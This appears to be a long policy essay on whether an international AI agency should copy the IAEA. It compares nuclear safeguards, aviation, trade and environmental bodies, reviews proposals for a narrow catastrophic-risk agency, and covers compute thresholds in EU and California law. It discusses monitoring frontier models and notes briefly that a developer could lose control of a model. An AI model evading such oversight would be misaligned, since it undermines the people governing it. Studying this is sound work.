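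Safeguards inspectors do not count a hospital's cobalt source for radiotherapy, because cobalt is not on the list of materials they track. They do count the uranium fuel in a reactor that makes isotopes for the same hospital. Both serve medicine, but only the fuel could help a state build a nuclear weapon. The inspectors need to know how much uranium there is and where it went, which does not require them to judge how the hospital treats its patients.

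Nuclear safeguards also require a threshold for how much material is a concern. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The definition allows for losses during manufacture.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
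| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The figures for enriched uranium refer to the uranium-235 it contains. If a power station's fuel is 5 percent uranium-235, one significant quantity is 1,500 kg of uranium. At 90 percent enrichment, it is about 28 kg. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. It allows seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel. These estimates help determine how soon inspectors must be able to notice a theft.

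Although inspectors can weigh plutonium precisely, experts disagree about how much should count as a significant quantity. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The figure is therefore a political question among its members as well as a technical one. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current values.

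The IAEA's full safeguards procedures apply to mined uranium only once it is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, and they can end when it has been used up or diluted beyond recovery. A state may also arrange with the agency to withdraw material from the procedures while the material powers a submarine. Neptunium and americium might both work in a bomb, but the Statute's definitions do not name them, so the IAEA monitors separated stocks under a special scheme with the states concerned. The Board of Governors may add materials to the definitions, but under the standard safeguards agreement, an addition made after the agreement takes effect binds a state only if that state accepts it.

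The agency's inspections have become more thorough but have not expanded to new uses of nuclear science. After the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some countries, the Board approved a Model Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives the agency more information and access in states that accept it. The protocol covers research on processes such as enrichment and reprocessing, but its definition of that research excludes medical and agricultural applications. Its drafters were worried about hidden routes to a bomb and wrote the exclusion so that inspectors would not have to deal with every laboratory that handles radioactive material.

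### Promotion, and the quarrel over farming that did not happen

The IAEA's other mandate, to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, has no such list. Article III of its Statute allows the agency to encourage research throughout the world, help members obtain equipment and materials, and train scientists. This work can extend to any field that uses the technology, including fields that other organizations cover. The drafters foresaw part of this difficulty and required the agency to consult the UN and the specialized agencies concerned when it sets safety standards, including standards for working conditions.

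The work of the IAEA and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) overlapped in agriculture. Before 1964, according to the IAEA, the FAO had an Atomic Energy Branch in its agriculture department, while the IAEA had an agriculture unit in its research department. The heads of the two organizations negotiated a merger of the programs, and on October 1, 1964 they opened a joint division in Vienna, now called the Joint FAO/IAEA Centre. Each staff member belongs to one parent organization but reports to both. Both governing bodies approve the program and the budget, according to the IAEA's page on the partnership, *Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations*.

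This account comes from the partners, who have little reason to dwell on disagreements. Still, the center has lasted for more than sixty years, which suggests that a body responsible for a technology can work jointly with one responsible for a field that uses it. Crop research is an easy case because neither organization needs to forbid anything. A joint center for AI in medicine might do equally well at testing methods and training hospital staff, but it would have a harder time if one parent organization wanted to approve a diagnostic tool and the other wanted to withdraw it.

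The promotion mandate also gives states with little interest in inspections a reason to join, as access to technology did in the earlier numerical example. An AI agency could do the same by inspecting a short list of items and offering technical help much more widely. Its founders would need to separate inspection from assistance in the statute, because a broad duty to help hospitals adopt AI would be a poor basis for claiming authority to regulate those hospitals.

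### Civil aviation, from hijacking to carbon dioxide

ICAO's founders limited it to civil aviation and excluded aircraft in military, customs and police service. The exclusion could not be complete because all aircraft share the same airspace. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention therefore requires states to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their military aircraft. In 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, member states adopted an amendment requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment took effect in 1998, but it did not make ICAO a regulator of air forces.

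Article 37 of the Chicago Convention lists subjects on which ICAO, the civil aviation agency, can adopt standards, such as customs procedures and accident investigation. It ends with an open clause that adds other matters concerning "the safety, regularity, and efficiency of air navigation" as they come to seem appropriate. The clause has allowed ICAO to take up problems that its founders never discussed.

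A state can depart from an ICAO standard, and its main duty when it does is to notify ICAO. According to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, this duty does not extend to recommended practices, a weaker kind of rule. States must also publish significant differences between their rules and ICAO's in the handbook of aeronautical information that airlines use, so that pilots know what to expect.

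Security shows how the organization's work grew. The convention's preamble warned in 1944 that the abuse of aviation could threaten general security, but the convention contained no plan for hijackers. ICAO's *Annex 17- Security*, a history of the rules, describes the steps that followed. ICAO first tried to address the problem through a treaty on offenses aboard aircraft, signed in Tokyo in 1963. Hijackings kept increasing, and in June 1970 ICAO held a special assembly devoted to security. States then signed two more treaties, on the seizure of aircraft and on sabotage, and on March 22, 1974 the ICAO Council adopted a new annex of security standards. The International Peace Institute (2012) adds that attacks in the 1980s led ICAO to set up a panel of security experts in 1986. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Council extended some of the standards to domestic flights, although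 ICAO's field is international aviation.

Climate change was harder to fit into ICAO's mandate than hijacking, because carbon dioxide from engines doesn't affect the safety or regularity of air navigation. ICAO had, however, adopted standards on aircraft noise in 1971 and later on engine emissions. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments asked industrialized countries to work through ICAO to limit greenhouse gases from international flights, which are hard to assign to any one country. Little happened until the European Union began charging airlines for emissions on flights to and from Europe in 2012. China, India and the United States objected, and the EU suspended the charge for most intercontinental flights while ICAO looked for a global solution. In 2016, ICAO's members agreed on a scheme under which airlines buy credits to offset emissions above a baseline, with participation voluntary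 until 2027.

In both cases ICAO took on a new concern but still dealt only with aviation. Its rules cover bombs in airline luggage, for example, but not bombs on trains. Limiting an agency to one activity seems to work well when the activity is easy to recognize, and people rarely dispute whether an aircraft is flying. "Using AI" is much vaguer. "Training a frontier model" is closer to flying because a developer knows when it is doing it, though "frontier" still needs a definition.

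ICAO's rule that countries may depart from a standard if they give notice would suit some AI standards better than others. If one country records a medical tool's error rate differently from its neighbors, notice of the difference lets hospitals adjust. But notice would not protect anyone from a country that trains, without precautions, a model able to help people make biological weapons. An agency for catastrophic risk could let states differ in how they meet a standard, but it could hardly let them ignore it.

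### Trade, labor and sea turtles

The WTO's limits are harder to describe because its agreements cover government measures that affect trade, and nearly any measure can. A pesticide ban affects fruit imports, and a fuel tax affects the price of steel. Members have therefore argued for decades about which of their other policies the organization should cover.

Labor standards caused the most bitter dispute. The trade rules that the WTO took over in 1995 let countries restrict imports made by prisoners but had almost nothing else on working conditions. The United States, France and several other rich countries wanted to discuss whether trade rules should help enforce basic labor rights. Many developing countries suspected that rich countries would use such rules to keep out cheap goods. At their first ministerial conference, in Singapore in December 1996, WTO members renewed their commitment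 to core labor standards but called the ILO "the competent body to set and deal with these standards". They also rejected using labor standards for protectionist purposes. The United States raised the subject again at the 1999 conference in Seattle, and the resistance it met was one reason the conference collapsed.

This referred labor standards to the ILO, which has weaker means of enforcement than the WTO. In 1998 the ILO adopted a declaration that all its members must respect certain basic principles, such as the abolition of child labor, even if they have not ratified the relevant conventions. The WTO can authorize tariffs against a member that ignores a ruling, but the ILO has no such power over a country that breaks these principles. Governments that wanted stronger enforcement put labor clauses into their own trade agreements with individual countries, so labor and trade remained connected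 outside the WTO.

Intellectual property, by contrast, was brought into the trade agreements of 1994, even though it already had its own UN agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization. The United States, Japan and European countries wanted patents and copyright backed by trade sanctions, and developing countries accepted this as part of a larger bargain that included better market access for their textiles and farm products. The states that wanted to include patents had more power, and more to offer, than the states that wanted to keep them out, and patents are not obviously closer to trade than factory conditions are. An AI agency's scope may likewise depend on states' bargaining power rather than on a careful analysis of the technology.

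The WTO has dealt with environmental questions mainly through disputes. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing crews to protect sea turtles from their nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, drawing on environmental treaties, decided that the turtles were an "exhaustible natural resource", which members may protect by restricting trade. But it ruled against the United States for applying the ban unfairly, because American officials had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. The United States changed how it applied the ban, and in 2001 the Appellate Body rejected a further challenge from Malaysia.

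The WTO had no mandate to protect turtles, but its judges had to take a view on conservation to settle a member's complaint. An AI body with a compulsory court would probably also have to consider subjects outside its mandate. If its statute covered only the safety of frontier models, and a country cited safety to block a foreign model that might displace workers, the developer's home state could complain that safety was a pretext. The judges would then have to consider employment policy to decide whether that was true. An inspectorate that reported facts to its members, as the IAEA's does, would face this problem less often.

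### The environment organization that states did not create

The environment is the closest precedent for the objection that a subject is too broad for one agency. When governments met in Stockholm in 1972, many accepted that the UN needed an environmental body, but agencies for farming, health, shipping and weather already did environmental work. Later that year, the General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as a small coordinating body within the UN rather than a specialized agency. UNEP depended largely on voluntary contributions, and governments expected it to encourage other organizations to act.

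By the 1990s states had negotiated separate treaties on ozone, climate, biodiversity and hazardous waste, each with its own secretariat and meetings. In 1997 Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and the leaders of Brazil, Singapore and South Africa proposed a global umbrella organization for the environment. Two years later Renato Ruggiero, the head of the WTO, called for a World Environment Organization as a counterpart to his own. Supporters thought such a body could coordinate the treaties, raise more money and give environment ministers an institution as strong as the one trade ministers had. Some wanted little more than to make UNEP a specialized agency. Others wanted to bring the treaties into a single organization, and a few wanted it to have enforcement powers.

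Opponents replied that almost everything governments do involves the environment. Farmers, power companies and fishing fleets cause much of the damage, so a body with authority over all the causes would have to take over much of the work of the FAO and other agencies, while one without it would be left with whatever work no other agency had claimed. Critics pose the same dilemma for an AI agency. Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental policy, added that supporters were mistaking a lack of political will for a flaw in how the institutions were organized. Many developing countries also feared that a powerful body would put conservation ahead of their growth, and the United States opposed creating a new agency.

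France continued to promote the idea, and more than forty governments supported a UN environment organization at a conference in Paris in 2007. At the Rio+20 summit in 2012, states agreed to smaller changes to UNEP instead. They promised it more secure funding from the UN's regular budget and opened its governing body, which had consisted of 58 states, to every UN member. That body became the UN Environment Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding. Governments also gave the conventions on hazardous waste, trade in dangerous chemicals and persistent pollutants a shared secretariat, though each convention has kept its own members and legal obligations.

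This history shows that the objection can prevail, but it does not prove that the objection was correct, because no one can compare the outcome with the organization that states rejected. The breadth of the subject also mattered less than it might seem. Much of the resistance concerned money, development and sovereignty, which would have divided states over a smaller body too.

One of the separate treaties, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, did very well, and its limits are fairly similar to the IAEA's. It covers particular chemicals listed in its annexes, rather than air pollution or harm to the atmosphere in general. States multiply the tonnes of each chemical by a number for the damage it does to ozone. A refrigerator factory and an aerosol factory come under the same controls if they use the same chemical. Members can speed up the reduction of a listed chemical by a vote that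 binds them all, but an amendment to add a new chemical binds only the states that ratify it, much as a new nuclear material binds only states that accept it. The treaty's drafters found a part of a broad subject that they could count. It also helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes arrived, and a good definition could not have brought about either.

### Electricity, uranium and AI

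Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology that no single agency governs. The International Electrotechnical Commission has written technical standards since 1906, national regulators supervise the grids, and medical, transport and labor authorities oversee the electrical machines in their fields. There seems to be little demand for a single world electricity agency. Klein and Patrick drew this comparison in their Carnegie paper.

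The comparison with electricity fits everyday uses of AI fairly well. It works less well for faults and dangerous abilities inside a model, which reach every customer. An electric current carries no trace of the power station it came from, so a fault in a French generator will not make an X-ray machine in Kenya misread a tumor. Electricity also has no small, identifiable part that could kill a great many people by itself. If it did, governments might well have left lamps and motors to their usual regulators and created a separate agency for the dangerous part, as they did with nuclear technology.

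Critics of an "IAEA for AI" often contrast the narrowness of nuclear weapons with the breadth of AI. Hatz found this contrast repeatedly in the literature, along with objections that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the field and that governments disagree about the risks. The contrast is slightly unfair, because it compares one use of nuclear technology with all the uses of AI. The IAEA's inspections were manageable because every route to a bomb went through a few scarce materials that inspectors could weigh. The better question for AI is whether its dangerous uses have a comparable bottleneck, for which training compute is the usual candidate.

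Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss the IAEA stress the limits of the model, and many reject a direct copy of any single institution. But Hatz's main finding is that researchers use the comparison for purposes other than copying an institution. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite the bold plans of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. These uses don't require the two technologies to be very similar, and differences can even be instructive. The review is a reasonable defense of studying nuclear history, but it is weaker evidence about how to design an agency. Hatz included only works that draw on a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, and people who thought the comparison worthless would seldom have written one.

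In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024), a researcher at the American research organization RAND, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people had already proposed parts of their governance as models for AI, and because they differ from each other. The ratings below are Vermeer's.

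| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The ratings are rough. Vermeer notes that the "No" for military uses of genetic engineering reflects biotechnology policy in the 1970s. The internet was also rated on its early years, when few people saw it as a danger to life. The table is still a useful warning, because the internet has no equivalent of the IAEA even though governments can control its cables and computers. A physical bottleneck makes inspection possible, but governments also need to agree that the danger is serious.

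The US government tried to restrict exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages, but without a bottleneck to control, it couldn't stop the algorithms and free programs that used them from spreading. Vermeer warns against any AI policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Genetic engineering is a more hopeful precedent for a technology that many people can use. In the 1970s scientists paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. They succeeded partly because they were a small community discussing technical safety. More people had a stake in the editing of human embryos, and they disagreed about ethics. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite existing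 rules.

Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI requires great resources and physical assets that governments can monitor, and if states agree on the danger, an agency like the IAEA could help. If the risks are small, governance could resemble that of the internet, with private bodies agreeing on standards. If dangerous models become cheap to make, governments would do better to build shared norms among researchers, as with genetic engineering, than to try to control the models as they once tried to control encryption.

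These three futures could all happen at once for different kinds of AI. A bank's hiring program, a frontier model and a small model adapted for crime do not need the same institution. Vermeer allows for this, but only if people can keep the categories separate. That is fairly easy with uranium, because a kilogram in a reactor cannot also be in a bomb, but a hospital and an army can use the same model at the same time. Once someone publishes a model's weights, no inspector can establish how many copies exist. Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to such a release. An agency that followed the IAEA's example would therefore have to do most of its work before a model left the developer, while there was still only one place to inspect.

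## The case for a narrow agency for catastrophic risk

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), co-founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever propose an international authority that would oversee only the most powerful AI projects, those above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Companies and open-source groups below the threshold would need no license and face no audit. The authority should focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and leave to individual countries questions "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say".

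This division suited OpenAI. Its founders considered the systems of 2023 about as risky as other internet technologies, so the agency would not have burdened any product the company was then selling. But people with no product to protect have proposed similar divisions. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) had already proposed an agency with a "clear and limited normative agenda" that would leave most uses of AI to national governments.

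The argument for a narrow agency is that only a few developers can make a model that could cause a catastrophe, and the harm would cross borders. Recognizing the danger requires expertise in the models themselves, however customers use them. Governments that will never agree about speech or labor may still share an interest in survival. On this view, one agency could therefore handle catastrophic risk and leave the rest of AI to other bodies.

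### A few developers, and harm that crosses borders

The claim about developers rests on the resources needed for training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, ten thousand times as many as for GPT-2. Another increase of that size by 2030 would take tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each of the items that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

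Belfield accepts that the plan would lose much of its appeal if larger models stopped getting better, or if developers learned to train them across many scattered computers. Falling costs are a more immediate problem. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, if a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today, someone else could match it for $100 million in two years and $10 million in four.

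A few developers will probably reach each dangerous ability first, but others will soon have it too. An agency that watched the first developers would gain a few years' warning, which could still be valuable. Ho and colleagues suggest that experts with early access to advanced models could study the threats and repair weak points in critical infrastructure before such models became widespread.

Few people dispute that catastrophic harm from AI could cross borders. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that people anywhere can use a model over the internet, thieves can copy it exactly, and someone can release a biological agent far from where it was designed. A government might also weaken its rules to help its own companies, which would put pressure on other governments to do the same.

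Fraud and propaganda also cross borders, but nobody proposes that an inspectorate handle every online fraud. Catastrophes differ because no court can remedy them afterwards, so rules against them have to work before anyone suffers harm, whichever country the developer is in.

### Experts on models, and agreement on survival

Most plans for a narrow agency rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* objects to evaluating a model in isolation, because safety depends on how people use a system and what they connect it to. This objection holds for the chest-scan tool, which may be safe as a second opinion but dangerous as the only reader of a scan. It is less convincing for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because that ability is dangerous wherever the wrong person can reach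 it.

Even so, machine-learning specialists can't judge that ability alone. They need virologists to say whether the model's instructions would work, and computer-security experts to say whether its attack code would. A narrow agency would need a few kinds of outside expertise, but not the labor lawyers and aviation engineers that an agency for all of AI would have to hire.

Trager and colleagues note that the European Union, the United States and China take different approaches to privacy, but they think all states share a great many interests in public safety. Bayer leaves privacy, bias and market regulation out of the proposed International AI Governance Organisation because global agreement on them "remains elusive". Bayer also warns the EU, the organisation's proposed leader, against writing its own contested values into the founding charter.

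### What the designs would cover

Although the designs share most of this reasoning, they define the field differently.

| Proposal | AI it would cover | Main means of control | Sharing of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Projects above a threshold of capability or resources | Inspections, audits, limits on deployment | None |
| Ho and colleagues | Advanced systems that pose significant global risks | Standards and possibly monitoring | Through a separate body |
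| Trager and colleagues | Civilian frontier models that endanger public safety | Certificates for countries, backed by trade bans | In the same body or a separate one |
| Chesterman | Autonomous weapons, uncontrollable AI, untraceable AI | Prohibitions, with enforcement in stages | In the same body |
| Belfield | The largest models, if they may endanger national security | Monitoring and data-center inspections | In the same body |
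| Bayer | Frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe | A registry that controls access to models | None |

Ho and colleagues describe four institutions, of which only the Advanced AI Governance Organization would be a regulator. If it monitored compliance, its methods could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centers. The Commission on Frontier AI would be a scientific panel. The Frontier AI Collaborative, run by governments and companies together, would acquire or build advanced models and distribute them to societies that the market serves badly. The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and model access they need to study safety.

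They acknowledge several weaknesses. International standards take a long time to write, while AI changes quickly. The Safety Project might not get access to companies' models, and it could draw researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful. The regulator would also struggle to decide which systems to leave alone, since billions of people already use AI and last year's most advanced models are widely available. They leave open how to group these functions, so their paper supports a narrow remit more clearly than it supports giving that remit to a single agency.

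Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators license models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the companies that train them, and large data centers. Their example of a compute threshold is 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Certified countries could ban imports of AI goods from uncertified ones and refuse to sell them chips.

Requiring countries to pass the import ban into law before they receive their own certificates would make the ban harder to evade. The ban would then apply to offenders by default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change its law. The drawback is that if one or two large markets left, others could follow. Small countries that cannot afford a regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies for them.

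This design excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect private companies to create the serious risks first and think military controls will take longer. Chesterman's agency would focus on autonomous weapons and on systems that people might be unable to control. He would also require states to prevent the deployment of AI that can't be traced to an owner, operator or manufacturer. That rule would cover small stock-trading programs as well as frontier models, so his agency would have few tasks but would deal with AI of every size.

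Belfield's International AI Agency would examine companies and their data centers directly. Its staff would first compare companies' promises with what they had published, then check remotely how data centers used their chips, and eventually visit the data centers. A companion treaty would stop countries that rejected the agency's safeguards from importing advanced chips. Belfield expects the agency to grow gradually out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes.

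Bayer relies instead on controlling application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections to developers' computers through which customers usually reach powerful models. The organization Bayer proposes would keep a registry of these connections for high-risk models and could remove anyone who broke its principles. Bayer acknowledges that people could avoid the registry through unlisted connections or closed private systems. This is a serious gap, because a developer could lose control of a model that it used only internally. The registry would also promote the "ethical use" of frontier models, extending company terms that forbid surveillance and disinformation. Those subjects are close to the divisive ones that Bayer wanted to keep out of the mandate.

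### The price of getting states to join

Most of these designs offer technology to attract countries like State B in the earlier example. Chesterman would copy the IAEA's bargain, in which countries get access to technology in return for accepting limits. Belfield gives the agency a "dual mandate" to promote frontier AI as well as make it safe, through training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good. Trager and colleagues want either their organization or a separate one to spread safe AI technology.

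The bargain greatly widens the agency's scope. Ho and colleagues warn that access to a model would not be enough for many poorer societies, which also need education, infrastructure and local businesses that can put it to use. If the agency offers a country a model that helps doctors diagnose disease, someone has to adapt it to local languages, connect the clinics and train the staff. These tasks fall within the work of health and development organizations.

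Sharing the technology may also work against the agency's main purpose. Ho and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model powerful enough to be worth distributing may also be dangerous, and that recipients could copy or misuse it. They propose leaving distribution to a separate Collaborative, which keeps the regulator's mandate narrow. Even with two bodies, the founders would have to make access to the technology conditional on accepting inspections.

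### Which AI problems need international rules

A narrow agency needs a principle for deciding what to leave out. OpenAI's founders gave speech as an example of what to leave out, but no general test. Chesterman reserves international rules for prohibitions that states cannot enforce consistently by themselves. Trager and colleagues ask whether states agree on minimum standards, which tests whether international rules are feasible more than whether they are needed.

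The most systematic attempt comes from Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, a paper from the University of Oxford. They consider four reasons for states to act together:

- One country's AI affects people in another.
- Companies can escape strict rules by moving to a country with weak ones.
- Some governments lack the means to regulate AI themselves.
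- Rules and systems in different countries have to work together.

The second is regulatory arbitrage. The United Nations University warns that poorly coordinated rules could lead to a race to the bottom that sacrifices safety and trust for quick gains.

The tests give different results for a model that can help design a pathogen and a program that ranks job applicants. The pathogen could spread abroad, the developer could move its training to a permissive country, and most governments could not test the model. All three are strong reasons for international rules. The hiring program mainly affects people who apply for jobs in one country. Its maker may be foreign, but the employer can't easily move the job to avoid the law. Some governments would still need help to check the program, so the case for international action is mixed.

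Dennis and colleagues applied their tests to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international action in five: overseeing companies that provide computing power, evaluating models, monitoring incidents, managing risk, and recording where digital content comes from. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, chip distribution, and reducing bias. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, a partner in the work, concludes that governments should handle these four nationally or with less international involvement.

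These results support much of the case for a narrow agency, because its core work would be evaluating models and overseeing computing power, and it would not cover bias or privacy. Trager and two others worked on both this paper and the certification plan, so the agreement is not fully independent. The match is also imperfect, since records of where a picture came from scored well despite having little to do with mass casualties. The distribution of chips did not score well, although Belfield's plan depends on controlling it.

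A narrow agency would find it especially hard to monitor incidents. If a hospital discovers that its model misreads grainy images, the flaw matters in other countries but doesn't threaten a catastrophe. An agency that kept strictly to existential risk would have no reason to collect the hospital's report. Some other body would have to collect it, or the founders would have to make the agency responsible for receiving reports on a wider range of incidents than it must act on.

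### Whether governments agree about the danger

Critics of an IAEA for AI often say that states agreed about nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the main AI powers already accept that frontier models could threaten national security, and that evaluations will provide evidence of how serious the threat is. That evidence would help settle disputes about existing models, but it would help less with the next generation, whose risks Belfield admits are less clear.

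A scientific panel might narrow the disagreement, but it would start with less material than climate scientists have. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers for a recent IPCC assessment, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023. Governments could also try to influence the panel's findings.

By September 2026, catastrophic AI risk had become a prominent topic at the UN. A candidate for UN chief wanted AI regulated similarly to nuclear weapons (AFP, in Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). A week later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked member states to cooperate on safety standards (Associated Press, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk,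 Aguirre (*Statement*, 2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

Speeches are easy for governments to make, and none of these calls obliged a state to admit an inspector. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, had found that many existing initiatives relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles. People who take the danger seriously also disagree about the remedy. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants a ban, whereas OpenAI's founders proposed an authority that would let developers build superintelligence under supervision. An agency's founders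 would have to choose between these aims before writing its statute.

In a later policy statement, OpenAI describes its aim in looser terms, promising to advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk and deciding when development should slow or stop. National regulators could achieve that by coordinating with each other, without a single agency.

States can share a wish to survive without supporting a particular treaty. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their own weapons while they negotiated about disarmament. Chesterman notes that the IAEA's own history describes the agency as "essentially irrelevant" to the nuclear arms race of the Cold War. An agency for frontier AI would reverse the treaty's arrangement, because its rules would fall most heavily on the strongest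 states' companies. Trager and colleagues write that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over atomic power or aviation, and that some states might use monitoring to learn about their rivals' technology.

Some proponents of a narrow agency would reserve board seats for the leading AI states and leave inspections to national regulators, so that less secret information would leave each country. Both measures would make it easier for those states to join, but would also give them more control over how strictly their companies are inspected.

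Some skeptics think no design can solve this. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that national interests, political incentives and bad timing make it nearly impossible to govern AI internationally in advance, and favors preparing for how states will react once transformative systems are in use. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises the United States to build domestic institutions that other countries could copy if a brief chance for cooperation arose. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

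Domestic institutions would still be useful if an agency came later, since the agency in Trager and colleagues' plan would certify national regulators. Chesterman also expects some obligations to come only after a disaster. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted a treaty that requires them to report dangerous releases of radiation, and Chesterman thinks they would probably accept a similar duty soon after the first true AI emergency. That expectation is reasonable, but the duty would come too late if the first emergency is the catastrophe that the agency was meant to prevent.

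### The harms a narrow agency would leave out

Critics think the proposal for a catastrophic-risk agency gets priorities backwards, because it would reserve the strongest international powers for a danger that may never materialize and leave weak or voluntary rules for harms that people already suffer. The agency would do nothing, for example, for a woman rejected by a biased hiring program. Most respondents to the UN's 2023 survey put present harms first too. Critics, including Roberts and colleagues, also suspect the motives of companies that favor a narrow agency. OpenAI's 2023 proposal gives some reason for this suspicion, since the company's founders wanted international oversight of future systems but thought society's existing approaches seemed adequate for current ones.

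One reply is that not all serious harms need an international agency. Dennis and colleagues' results suggest that states gain less by acting together on bias than on evaluating dangerous models. Chesterman thinks legislatures, courts and existing regulators can deal with most uses of AI, and would add a national ombudsperson to investigate harms they miss. This is a good answer for a country with capable institutions but a poor one for a country whose regulator cannot examine a foreign company's hiring software. Dennis and colleagues list uneven capacity among their four reasons for international action.

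The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* considers a similar choice within one country. It recommends that if the British government begins with a narrow bill on frontier safety, it should explicitly present the bill as an early part of a broader effort. A treaty's preamble could give the same assurance, but that would not fund the broader work. Critics could more usefully ask for a specific commitment alongside the treaty, such as funding for poorer countries' regulators or a way for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

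The agency's work could also help with ordinary harms. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, companies would have to tell national regulators how they trained a frontier model and what data they used. An official investigating why a hiring program favored men could use that information if the law allowed the frontier regulator to share it.

It is hard to establish whether attention to catastrophe crowds out other work. The ILO took up its platform convention in about the same year that OpenAI's founders made their proposal, and adopted it while the debate about superintelligence was growing. Governments were evidently able to work on both subjects, but the ILO did not yet have to compete with a frontier AI agency for money or staff.

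## Whether the limits of frontier risk can be measured

An agency for catastrophic risk from frontier AI would need a test that developers could apply themselves to determine whether their models are covered. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have already had to choose such a test, and they have considered how much computation went into training a model, what the model can do, how large its developer is, and what kind of harm they want to prevent.

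### The definitions now in law

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Regulators presume that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. A developer can contest the presumption but must supply the evidence and obey the rules in the meantime. Officials can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

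*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. A "large frontier developer", one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

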